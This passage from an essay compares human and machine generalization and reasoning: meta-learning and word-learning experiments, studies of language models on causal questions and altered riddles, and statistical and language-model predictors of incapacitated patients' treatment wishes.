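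Lake and Baroni replied with an experiment in *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). They trained a transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each in a different invented language. A puzzle might show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, and then ask what "wif fep" means (three green circles). The words changed meaning from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering earlier meanings didn't help. To do well, the network had to work out each word's meaning from the puzzle's examples and combine those meanings.

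On a puzzle of this kind, people gave the fully systematic answer about 80 percent of the time, and the network did about as well. It also made some of the same mistakes, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. These shared mistakes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lake and Baroni had included mistakes of this sort in the training answers.

The network failed some other tests, which required it to produce sequences longer than those it had practised or to handle certain new sentence structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. A person who understood the rule for nesting could in principle apply it to one more level, though few of us could follow a spoken sentence with six nested clauses.

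This result refutes the claim that an ordinary network can't be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why thinkers have to be systematic, and the result doesn't fully answer them, because this network became systematic only in the ways it had practised. Perhaps people need practice too, but some of the ability appears very early. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) describe an experiment in which seven-month-old infants recognised the pattern ABA in syllables they had not heard before.

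### One pepper or three

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that people learn far more from a few examples than neural networks do. One of their cases was a network that practised the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the human player in the comparison, and still played much worse.

People can also learn from how someone chose the examples. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum taught people new words by pointing at objects. After seeing one green pepper called a "fep", most adults applied the word to peppers of other colours. After seeing three green peppers called "feps", they applied it only to green ones. An exemplar model with fixed weights predicts the opposite. Each new green pepper adds to a red pepper's summed similarity to the known feps, so the model becomes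 more likely to call the red pepper a fep.

Xu and Tenenbaum explained the result with Bayes' rule. Suppose the shop has 40 peppers, 10 of them green. You start out thinking there is a 90 percent chance that "fep" means any pepper and a 10 percent chance that it means only green ones. If someone picks feps at random to show you, the chance of seeing a particular sequence of n green peppers is (1/40)ⁿ if every pepper is a fep and (1/10)ⁿ if only the green ones are. Each green pepper therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow meaning over the broad one by four, because seeing only green peppers would be a coincidence if red ones were feps too.

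The calculation changes if the shopkeeper picks up peppers without thinking about feps and then tells you whether each one is a fep. He would call a green pepper a fep under either the narrow or the broad meaning, so his answers give you no reason to prefer one over the other.

| Green peppers called "fep" | Probability of "any pepper" if he picked them as feps | Probability of "any pepper" if he picked them without regard to the word |
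|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this difference in another 2007 paper, *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning*. Adults and preschool children kept to the narrow meaning when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen all three examples. They generalized more widely when they had chosen two of the three themselves.

But people don't start from nothing either. An adult who learns "fep" from one pepper has spent years learning about vegetables and how people use words, so it seems fair to let the network learn a lot beforehand too. Giallanza and colleagues' network had such a background and showed an effect much like the one with the peppers. People who hear that brown bears have some property find it less likely that buffalo have it if they also hear that grizzly bears do. The network's ratings also fell when the researchers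 added a second, closely related animal. The network had learned that two bears are more likely to appear together in an episode about bears than in one about animals in general, so nobody had to program it to prefer narrow categories.

GPT-4's ratings moved in the opposite direction on such arguments, but it is a 2023 model and a poor guide to current systems. Thalmann and Schulz recommend a set of puzzles by Chollet as a first step towards testing generalization separately from experience. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model solved 97.5 percent of the first version of the set. So at least some current systems can learn a new rule from a few examples.

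This doesn't show that they need as little experience as people do, since developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles first. The puzzles also don't test the more interesting half of Xu and Tenenbaum's finding, because a designer picked every example to illustrate the rule. Everyday records are rarely selected that way. If colleagues have stopped sending a user the invitations they know she would decline, her record of acceptances makes her look more willing to accept than she is. Her secretary may know why those invitations stopped, but a program would have to learn to take into account how its cases were selected.

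### Accounts that combine rules and similarity

All four arguments present similarity and rules as competing explanations, but many psychologists now think that people use both. In *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, Sloman (1996) proposed that one system works by association and similarity and another by rules, and that both can answer the same question. His main evidence was that people can feel drawn to two contradictory answers at once. For example, a whale still looks like a fish to someone who knows that it is a mammal. Allen and Brooks's volunteers, who knew the rule for builders and diggers but were still misled by familiar-looking animals, seem to fit this account well.

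Hahn and Chater (1998) argue in *Similarity and Rules* that someone who applies a rule compares a new case with an abstract condition it must match completely, whereas someone who goes by similarity compares it with a stored case that is about as detailed, and accepts a partial match. "Decline every meeting after two on Fridays" is a rule because a meeting at ten to two doesn't count, however much it resembles the others. But abstractness and strictness are both matters of degree, so there are many possibilities between rules and similarity.

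Other accounts derive similarity from rules. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, consider the old dispute largely settled in favour of hybrid models, many of them based on Bayes' rule. Suppose the secretary knows that his employer accepts half-hour meetings, and he thinks her limit is equally likely to be 30, 60 or 90 minutes. A 60-minute meeting is acceptable under two of these three rules and a 90-minute meeting under only one, so his confidence that she will accept falls from 1 at 30 minutes to 0.67 at 60 and 0.33 at 90. He seems to judge new meetings by their similarity to the half-hour ones, although every possibility he considered was a strict rule.

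Thalmann and Schulz report that people tend to start with a simple rule and rely more on remembered examples as those become familiar. They think AI systems generalise by the same mechanisms as people but extract different patterns from what they observe. For example, a network may recognise cows partly by the green field behind them, while a person has seen cows from many angles and in many situations.

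If these accounts are right, the claim that people use rules and machines match patterns is wrong about people, and Dasgupta and colleagues' results cast doubt on the part about machines too.

### Does a language model reason?

Two recent papers reach opposite conclusions about whether language models reason. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that they are statistical pattern matchers and do not. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, which here means a function that turns a limited stretch of text into probabilities for the next token. Nothing in training forces those probabilities to follow the rules of logic. Højer says that when a model's answers look logical, they reflect regularities in its training data.

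He proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic:

- Sensitivity to irrelevant changes, ε. Rewrite a question without changing its logic, for example by changing the names, and add up how much the probability of each possible next token changes. Half the total is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and ε is an upper limit on this distance over all such rewrites.
- Shortfall on valid inferences, δ. Give the model premises from which a conclusion follows, and see how far the probability of that conclusion falls below 1. Again, δ is an upper limit.

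Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 and the only other answer 0.03. When the names are changed, the probabilities become 0.91 and 0.09. The distance between the two distributions is half of 0.06 + 0.06, so ε is at least 0.06. The wrong answer's probability reached 0.09, so δ is at least 0.09. A perfect logician would score zero on both. But Højer wouldn't count good scores as proof of reasoning, because they would only show that a model's probabilities are stable.

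Calling a language model a Markov kernel does little to show that it can't reason. A hand-written proof checker with limited memory is also a Markov kernel, since we can describe it as giving a probability of 1 to every correct verdict. Højer's better point is that training doesn't guarantee logical answers, but nothing guarantees that people will answer logically either. If reasoning requires an ε of zero, then Allen and Brooks's volunteers were not reasoning, and few other people ever do.

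In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue the opposite. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and think behaviour alone can show it. On this view, current models count as reasoning because they write out steps, test them and correct some of their own mistakes, even if they only imitate a person thinking aloud. Children also learn much of their reasoning by imitation before they understand the principles behind it.

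Kempt and Lavie also describe how training has changed. After learning to predict text, a model is trained further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and this strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This weakens Højer's claim that a model is only optimized to give the most likely next token in a body of text, though the further training doesn't guarantee valid logic.

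Kempt and Lavie discuss an objection by Felin and Holweg (2024), who argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people reason from causal theories and can therefore believe things that existing data count against. One of their examples is the belief in powered flight before anyone had flown. Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning is brittle and poorly grounded in the world, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. But they point out that most people, most of the time, don't reason like Newton, and that quick everyday judgement also relies on experience more than on theory.

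The disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning". Højer reserves it for a logical process, while Kempt and Lavie apply it to a kind of performance, though they agree with him that models work very differently from people. A more substantial question is whether the written steps contribute to the answer. Højer mentions a finding that training with meaningless or invalid steps can improve performance on certain tasks, and Kempt and Lavie mention one in which filler tokens successfully replaced written steps. Text without content can't be a step in an argument, so on those tasks, at least, the model was not reasoning through the text it wrote.

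### What would show a difference in kind

We can't tell from the size of a gap between people and machines whether the difference is one of kind or of degree. A difference of degree should shrink as the weaker side gets more of what it already has, such as examples, practice or connections, whereas a difference in kind would remain.

The clearest evidence for a difference in kind would be a proof that a type of system can't make an inference that people make easily. Lippl and Stachenfeld's proof about the project names is one, but it covers only machines with a fixed measure of similarity.

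Opposite reactions to the same evidence are a weaker sign of a difference in kind. A third green pepper makes people narrow the meaning of "fep", but it makes a simple exemplar model broaden it, and giving that model more green peppers only increases the error. The model must therefore lack something that people have, but Giallanza and colleagues' network suggests that a similar model with flexible weights may have it.

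On the questions about bats and penguins, GPT-3.5 chose the item with the shared feature 24 percent of the time, GPT-4 did so 71 percent of the time, and people did so 84 percent of the time. Here the gap between the models and people looks like a difference of degree. On the arguments about robins, spiders and bees, however, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human preference 3.75 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 1.25 percent. If much later models still gave such answers after far more training, I would take the idea of a difference in kind more seriously. Two older models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

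*On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews two comparisons of people with AI systems and recommends looking at more than benchmark accuracy. If human and machine reasoning differ only in degree, we would expect the same changes to a problem, such as deeper nesting or misleading names, to make it harder for both, even if one starts to fail sooner.

The learner that reasons more like a logician also does not always generalize better. Thalmann and Schulz describe a study that trained people and rats on categories that required combining two features, so no simple rule could capture them. Both learned the training items equally well. On new items, the rats did about as well as before, while the people did much worse, apparently because they kept looking for a simple rule.

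## What side-by-side tests of people and language models show

Two studies from 2026 gave people and language models the same questions, and their results seem to conflict. People and models tended to make the same mistakes on questions about everyday events but made opposite mistakes on riddles.

### Everyday causes and effects

For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short questions, each with a blank and two possible answers. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets colder or warmer. Other questions give the outcome and ask for the cause, or ask where something is after Ali turns or walks. Each of 142 people recruited online answered 55 questions, so about eighteen people answered each question. The researchers also tested 46 language models.

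People gave the intended answer 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 percent. A small Google model, gemma-4-12b, scored only 61 percent, but its results matched people's most closely.

To measure this fit, Studdiford and Lupyan recorded how much more strongly the model favoured the right option than the wrong one. They averaged this margin, and people's accuracy, within 22 groups of questions (eleven subjects, each with either the cause or the outcome missing). The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.89, so the same kinds of question were hard for both people and the model. Within a group, the match between people and the model on individual questions was only moderate.

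People and language models both did well when an action had its usual effect and worse when a small change prevented it. With the soup on the stove, 85 percent of people said correctly that it would get warmer. With the soup on the table, only 31 percent said it would get colder. But when the question said that the soup got colder and asked where it was, 95 percent chose the table over the stove. People could evidently work out that soup on a table cools even when the stove is on, yet most missed it when asked what would happen to the soup.

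In six further sets of questions, the questions within each set differed by only one noun. When asked about Ali turning on the stove, 79 percent of people said that coffee on the table gets colder, but fewer than 1 percent said the same of stew. When Ali knocked over an empty container, people were twice as likely to think it had wet the table if it was a teapot than if it was a jar. These look like content effects, changes in accuracy caused by details that should not matter. Gemma-4-12b was even more sensitive to the nouns than people were, and the correlation between its results and theirs was 0.40.

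To check whether people were just guessing, the researchers tested a second group of 70 people (49 according to the paper's methods section) and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Guessing can't explain why the odds of a wrong second answer were 3.84 times as high after a wrong first answer, or why some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

### Are they really mistakes?

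The retest doesn't rule out the possibility that people interpreted the questions sensibly but differently from the researchers. Someone who reads that the stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may suppose that Ali is about to heat the stew, since the writer presumably had some reason to mention the stove. People rarely reheat coffee on a stove. If Ali is about to heat the stew, "warmer" is a good answer, and a person who chose it once would choose it again. This interpretation would also explain why people agreed so closely. If they had been confused about the stew, far more than 1 percent of them would have picked "colder" by chance.

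Some of the intended answers are also doubtful. In one question, a bowling ball is close to Ali and he throws it. The intended answer is that the ball is still close to him, and only 10 percent of people agreed. In another, a painting is on Ali's left and someone moves it left. The intended answer is that it is now on his right. But in the mirror-image question, a painting on his right that moves right is supposed to stay on his right. The two answers can't both be correct, and the 70 percent of people who put the first painting on Ali's left were marked wrong.

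People's mistakes on the compass questions are harder to excuse. If a box is east of Ali, it is still east of him after he turns around, but only 36 percent of people said so. The evidence that content matters here is weaker than it looks. Studdiford and Lupyan stress that people did better with distant places such as Chicago than with nearby things such as paintings, but the difference was only 64 percent against 58, and the two groups contained different kinds of questions. In one closely matched pair, people did better with the nearby thing. 65 percent knew that a box to the north stays to the north when Ali turns around, and 50 percent knew this of Milwaukee. Few people answered each question, so this one pair proves little either way.

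Some of the shared errors are real, but the figure of 71 percent probably understates how well people reason. The stew result supports a narrower claim than the researchers make. People answered "warmer" by drawing on what they know about stew, which is pattern matching, but if "warmer" is a reasonable answer, the result doesn't show that pattern matching led them to a mistake.

### Switching off parts of the models

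People and models could give similar answers for different reasons, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models for the parts responsible for the similarity. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later positions in the text.

The researchers first sorted the heads into two kinds. In one question, a painting is north of Ali and he turns around. Changing "painting" to "vase" alters the content but not the right answer, while changing "north" to "south" alters the relation and reverses the answer. For each head, the researchers estimated how much the model's margin in favour of the right answer to the original question would fall if that head alone behaved as it does on the changed question. If the margin is 4, and the "vase" version of the head lowers it to 1 while the "south" version lowers it to 3.5, the head has a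 content score of 3 and an abstraction score of 0.5. The researchers averaged these scores over all the questions, using three changes of each kind. They called a head content-sensitive if its content score was much higher than its abstraction score, and abstraction-sensitive if its abstraction score was much higher.

Then they switched heads off by setting their output to zero, starting with the most content-sensitive, until half the heads in the model were off. They did the same with the abstraction-sensitive heads and with heads picked at random. In gemma-4-12b, the correlation with people's accuracy was on average about 0.2 lower after they removed content-sensitive heads than after they removed the same number of abstraction-sensitive or random heads. Across fifteen models, the difference was about 0.13. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads lowered the correlation less than removing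 random ones.

This is good evidence that models need information about the particular content to answer as people do, but weaker evidence that the content-sensitive heads specifically cause the human-like errors. Across the fifteen models, removing these heads also lowered accuracy more than the control removals did, so part of the lost match with human answers may come from general damage. The content-sensitive heads also tend to sit in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt all the later ones. Removing random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

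The experiment shows how some models come to resemble people. Nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person, if there are any, so any conclusion about how people reason relies on the similarity between their answers and the models'. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract causes and that the models do too. Someone who puts the painting in the wrong direction can usually see the mistake when asked to think again.

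### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected thirty riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. Nine models each answered all sixty questions ten times. A hundred people each answered three real riddles and three altered ones, on paper and with no time limit.

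| | Real riddles, percent right | Altered riddles, percent right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

Taking all the questions together, people got 65.8 percent right and the models 67.9, so the overall scores hide the difference.

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8 percent came from looking for a trick. People's errors were more varied. Of their wrong answers to real riddles, 57.6 percent took the question at face value, and most of the rest were failed attempts to find the trick.

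These scores depend on which answers count as correct. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found that some other answers made sense and accepted those too. This raised people's score on the real riddles from 36.7 to 50.5 percent. Under either scoring scheme, the models did worse on the altered riddles and people did better.

Fascendini and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that models respond to how a problem looks and do not evaluate what it requires. Changing the wording did affect the models, which looked for a trick in 83 percent of their answers to real riddles and 50 percent of their answers to altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever looked for a trick in an altered riddle and did better than people on both kinds. The other eight models scored about 46 percent on average on the altered riddles.

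### Had the models memorized the riddles?

The real riddles are widely available online, so the models may have recalled the answers. To check, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the true ending, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reached that score on 43 percent of the riddles, and Qwen3.5 did on 3 percent.

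Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This alone doesn't show that they were recalling answers, because a more capable model may be better at both remembering and solving. Comparing individual riddles is more informative. When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the true text, its odds of solving that riddle were 43 percent higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24 percent lower. General ability would have helped with both versions, whereas a remembered answer helps with the original and interferes with the altered one.

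But a model can memorize riddles and still solve altered versions of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved 86 percent of the altered ones, while Claude solved 35 percent.

The models also had little opportunity to reason through the riddles. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that no model wrote out extended reasoning before answering. They explicitly disabled extended reasoning only for Qwen3.5, because its long answers kept exceeding the provider's time limit, and ran the other models on default settings. If one provider's default included reasoning that the researchers didn't see, that could help explain a score like Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The study therefore shows how these models answer riddles quickly, but not whether they would still fall for the altered versions if, like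 the human participants, they had time to check.

### Different past cases

The two studies may differ because of which past cases people and models had to draw on. People have seen many stoves heat food, and models have read about many, so both may expect a stove to warm the stew even when the stew is somewhere else. With the riddles, the models had often seen the original, but most of the people had not. The researchers dropped only 8 of the 600 human answers because the person already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy and his horse can't be misled by remembering its answer.

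People who do have such a memory can make the same kind of mistake, as Allen and Brooks's volunteers did with the builders and diggers. An altered riddle, like the misleading animals in that experiment, resembles an old case but needs a different answer. On this account, people and models both make mistakes when a new case differs from a familiar one in a detail that matters, and they make different mistakes when they know different cases.

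This kind of explanation is easy to give after the fact, because we can always suppose that a learner had seen whatever cases would account for its errors. Researchers could test it by teaching people the original riddles until the answers were familiar, then giving them the altered ones. If people still got 80 percent right, the models' larger stock of riddles would not be enough to explain the difference, which would lie in how people use what they remember.

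Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, came close to giving people and networks the same experience, though with much simpler material. They taught 207 people to sort eight drawings of bugs that differed in wings, body pattern and antennae. One feature gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. They also trained 207 small neural networks from scratch, giving each the same 240 examples in the same order as one of the people.

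The people and the networks both learned the rule first and wrongly applied it to the exceptions. In the first fifth of training, people who saw all the bugs mixed together got only 44 percent of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44 percent before it recovered. Smith and Minda's students had made the same mistake with wysezo.

The order of the examples also mattered to both. The table shows how many learners followed the rule and its exceptions in the final test:

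| Order of examples | People, percent | Networks, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, exceptions added gradually | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| Mixed throughout | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Many exceptions at first, none at the end | 19.4 | 29.2 |

Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise level to match people's average accuracy, so some of this likeness was built in. Their second experiment is a better test because it kept those settings. They reasoned that a learner who has found a feature useless stops representing it and then has trouble noticing when it starts to matter. In a network, a feature that produces almost no activity also produces almost no correction during training. Adding exceptions gradually should therefore help more when a learner has more to unlearn.

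To test this, they first trained people and networks on other bugs, using either a rule in which one feature decided everything or one in which two features mattered together. Then all of them learned the rule with exceptions. In the networks, adding the exceptions gradually raised accuracy on them by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature training and by 1.8 points after two-feature training. Among 1,027 people, the benefit was also larger after one-feature training. Adding the exceptions gradually raised the share who had mastered the rule with its exceptions by the last block from 42 to 79 percent after one-feature training, and from 51 to 73 percent after two-feature training.

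However, gradually adding exceptions also improved people's accuracy on the ordinary bugs, whereas it made the networks slightly worse at them. The study covers only eight bugs and a network with 32 units in its middle layer, so it is limited evidence about language models. It does show that people and networks can make similar mistakes while learning from the same cases in the same order.

### Different ideas of what is similar

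People and networks can also disagree because they compare the same cases in different respects. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes work on this at Google DeepMind, led by Lukas Muttenthaler and published in *Nature*. People and image-recognition networks saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most networks chose the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background.

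The team tried to remove this difference through training. They had millions of human odd-one-out choices, but these covered only a few thousand pictures, and a large network trained directly on so few would fit them too closely and lose earlier skills. So they first trained a small add-on to an existing network, leaving the network unchanged, until the combination chose much as people do. They used it to generate millions of human-like choices about a million other pictures, then trained other networks on those choices.

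Afterwards the networks' answers matched people's substantially more often, including on tests not used in training. Their choices were less certain on questions that people took longer to answer. The networks also did better at learning a new category from a single picture and at recognising things in unfamiliar types of image. Lampinen and Greff are reporting their own team's work, but the result fits Battleday and colleagues' finding about how much the description of a picture matters.

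Training also complicates any comparison of errors between people and models. The retrained networks agree with people because they were trained to, so this is poor evidence that networks would judge similarity as people do without such training. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which may also explain some of their likeness to people on the soup and compass questions.

### Stronger models and human errors

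In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, the model that matched people most closely got 61 percent of the questions right. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 matched people less well because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise solved far more of the real riddles than people did. A finding that models err as people do may therefore hold only for models of a certain strength, and newer models may resemble people even less.

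But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are also strong models, and they avoided the errors people make on the real riddles while making many more errors than people on the altered ones. Greater ability changed which questions these models got wrong but did not make their remaining errors more like ours.

We don't know whether the more accurate models reason differently or just match patterns better. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that further training may have taught these models to form abstractions that suit the task, but they could not inspect the models to check. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, wrote more on questions that people got wrong more often, even after the researchers controlled for question type and for how difficult the question was for a smaller model.

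## How accurately relatives, statistics and models predict one person's wishes

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative to make the treatment decision she would have made. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment and the person who applies it a surrogate. Researchers have also given the task to statistical formulas and language models, so we can compare how well each does.

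### How often relatives are right

An unconscious patient can't say whether her surrogate guessed correctly, so researchers ask people who can still answer what they would want in an imagined situation, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. The researchers ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

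Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers, reports that the studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and compared 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 percent of the time.

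The two most popular remedies did not seem to help. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than relatives assigned by default, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

The evidence on whether discussing preferences makes surrogates more accurate is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In a 1997 study on the same list, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a member of the research team. Accuracy in that study ranged from 17 percent on one scenario to 97 percent on another, so an average can hide large differences between scenarios. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older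 couples, cites evidence that discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If surrogates stop saying "I don't know" without becoming more accurate, a doctor can no longer tell when a surrogate is guessing.

Surrogates also have trouble setting their own wishes aside, as Tarantola and colleagues' participants did with snacks. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but also drew on their own, and suggests that differences in how partners feel about risk may explain some of the errors.

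### What a score of 70 percent can hide

Suppose 100 patients say whether they would want resuscitation, and 70 say yes. A stranger who knows nothing about any individual patient and answers "yes" every time is right 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than the surrogates in the review.

Now suppose each patient has a daughter who predicts her answer, and the daughters are also right 70 percent of the time:

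| | Right about the 70 who want resuscitation | Right about the 30 who don't | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who always says "yes" | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Daughters | 55 | 15 | 70 |

The daughters know something about their mothers. They say "yes" for 79 percent of the patients who want resuscitation and for only 50 percent of those who don't, whereas the stranger says "yes" for everyone. Kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues applied to errors, measures this difference by correcting agreement for chance. The daughters say "yes" for 70 percent of the patients, so random guesses at that rate would agree with their mothers in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the cases. Their kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. The stranger's agreement of 0.70 is exactly what chance would produce, so his kappa is 0.

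Real surrogates can do worse than this stranger. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs about four choices a stroke patient might face. The surrogates were right 76.5 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.18 for the first choice and −0.02 for the last. The study's counts also show how someone would have scored by always giving the answer that most patients gave:

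| Choice | Surrogates, percent right | Always the majority answer, percent right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96 | 97.5 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87 | 90.5 |
| The drug or a standard randomized trial | 74 | 78.5 |

Only five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug in the first scenario, and the surrogates identified one of them. Using the majority's preference as a guess requires knowing it, which is easy for the drug but harder for an unfamiliar trial. Still, surrogates are supposed to know when a patient differs from other people, and these surrogates mostly didn't.

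### Predicting from similar patients

If relatives add so little, it might be better to ask what similar patients want. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a method, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preference from her own characteristics, much as someone's film ratings can be predicted from those of people with similar tastes.

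In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They wrote that if 90 percent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in his condition, this is strong evidence that he would too.

They had no data that detailed, so they tested a much cruder predictor. It used a single rule, drawn from surveys of the American public: the patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios for which they had enough information, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 percent. (Both scores are well above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones left out.)

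The rule uses information about the medical situation but none about the patient, so it predicts what most people would want in that situation. Its tie with the surrogates is therefore weak evidence about whether statistics can capture an individual's wishes. The tie does suggest that, on these questions, knowing the patient for years made the surrogates almost no more accurate than a survey of strangers.

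*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a more serious test, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The data included whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic details, a second on information likely to be in a patient's health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

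This is good evidence for preferring the models to a partner's guess, because the partners answered the same question about the same people. It is weaker evidence that the models can distinguish one person's wishes from another's. If 68 percent of participants had wanted resuscitation, for example, the best model would have been less than three percentage points more accurate than guessing that everyone wanted it.

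### Are other people's wishes the right kind of evidence?

Many critics would object to such a predictor even if it were more accurate than relatives. Suppose 1,000 people watched a show, but only 100 bought tickets and the rest climbed over the fence. Any particular spectator has a 90 percent chance of having climbed over, but most of us think a court should not fine one of them on that ground alone. Lawyers call this naked statistical evidence. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that preference predictors raise the same problem, and that anyone who thinks such evidence isn't good enough in court should worry about relying on it to choose a patient's treatment.

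One explanation of what is wrong with the evidence is that it would be the same if this spectator had paid. Likewise, the figure of 90 percent for antibiotics would be the same if the man with Alzheimer's disease were one of the 10 percent who want them. But if his daughter remembers him saying that he never wanted to end up like his brother, her evidence depends on how he felt, because he would probably have said something else if he had felt differently.

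A related objection concerns autonomy, a person's right to run her own life. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, holds that factors reflecting a patient's own values should guide decisions about her treatment, and that correlations with race, age or income don't reflect those values. On this view, a correct prediction can still fail to respect her because it ignores her reasons.

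A court that lacks evidence about one spectator can leave him alone, but doctors must either give the antibiotics or withhold them, and either choice may be against the patient's wishes. Relatives also rely on general beliefs about people. A son who says that nobody would want to live like this is making a statistical claim, probably without having checked it.

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people might state in advance whether they would rather have a surrogate or a predictor decide for them. If a patient chose the predictor, following it would carry out her own decision, even though its evidence came from other people. But many of the patients for whom doctors most need a prediction never recorded any instructions.

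The objection seems strong when a relative has real evidence of what the patient thought, but weak when the relative is guessing. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had acted as surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, although they thought surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's wishes would not have helped them.

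### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed further training a large language model on material by or about a single patient, so that its predictions would be based on her own values and not just her age and religion.

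As of April 2026, the team had not finished and tested a full prototype. Their paper *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) replies to critics who say a language model could never understand a patient's reasons. It argues that this depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding requires a subjective feeling of grasping how things fit together, the model probably can't have it, but many theorists use the word less strictly. The paper also notes that two of the critics, Starke and Jox, later built the Swiss predictor.

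The personalized version may still rely on statistics about other people, because the further training adds one person's words to a model that has already learned from the words of many others. Relatives don't need a model to read a patient's plain statement that she would refuse a ventilator. If she never mentioned ventilators, the model has to guess, and it may base the guess on what people who write like her tend to want.

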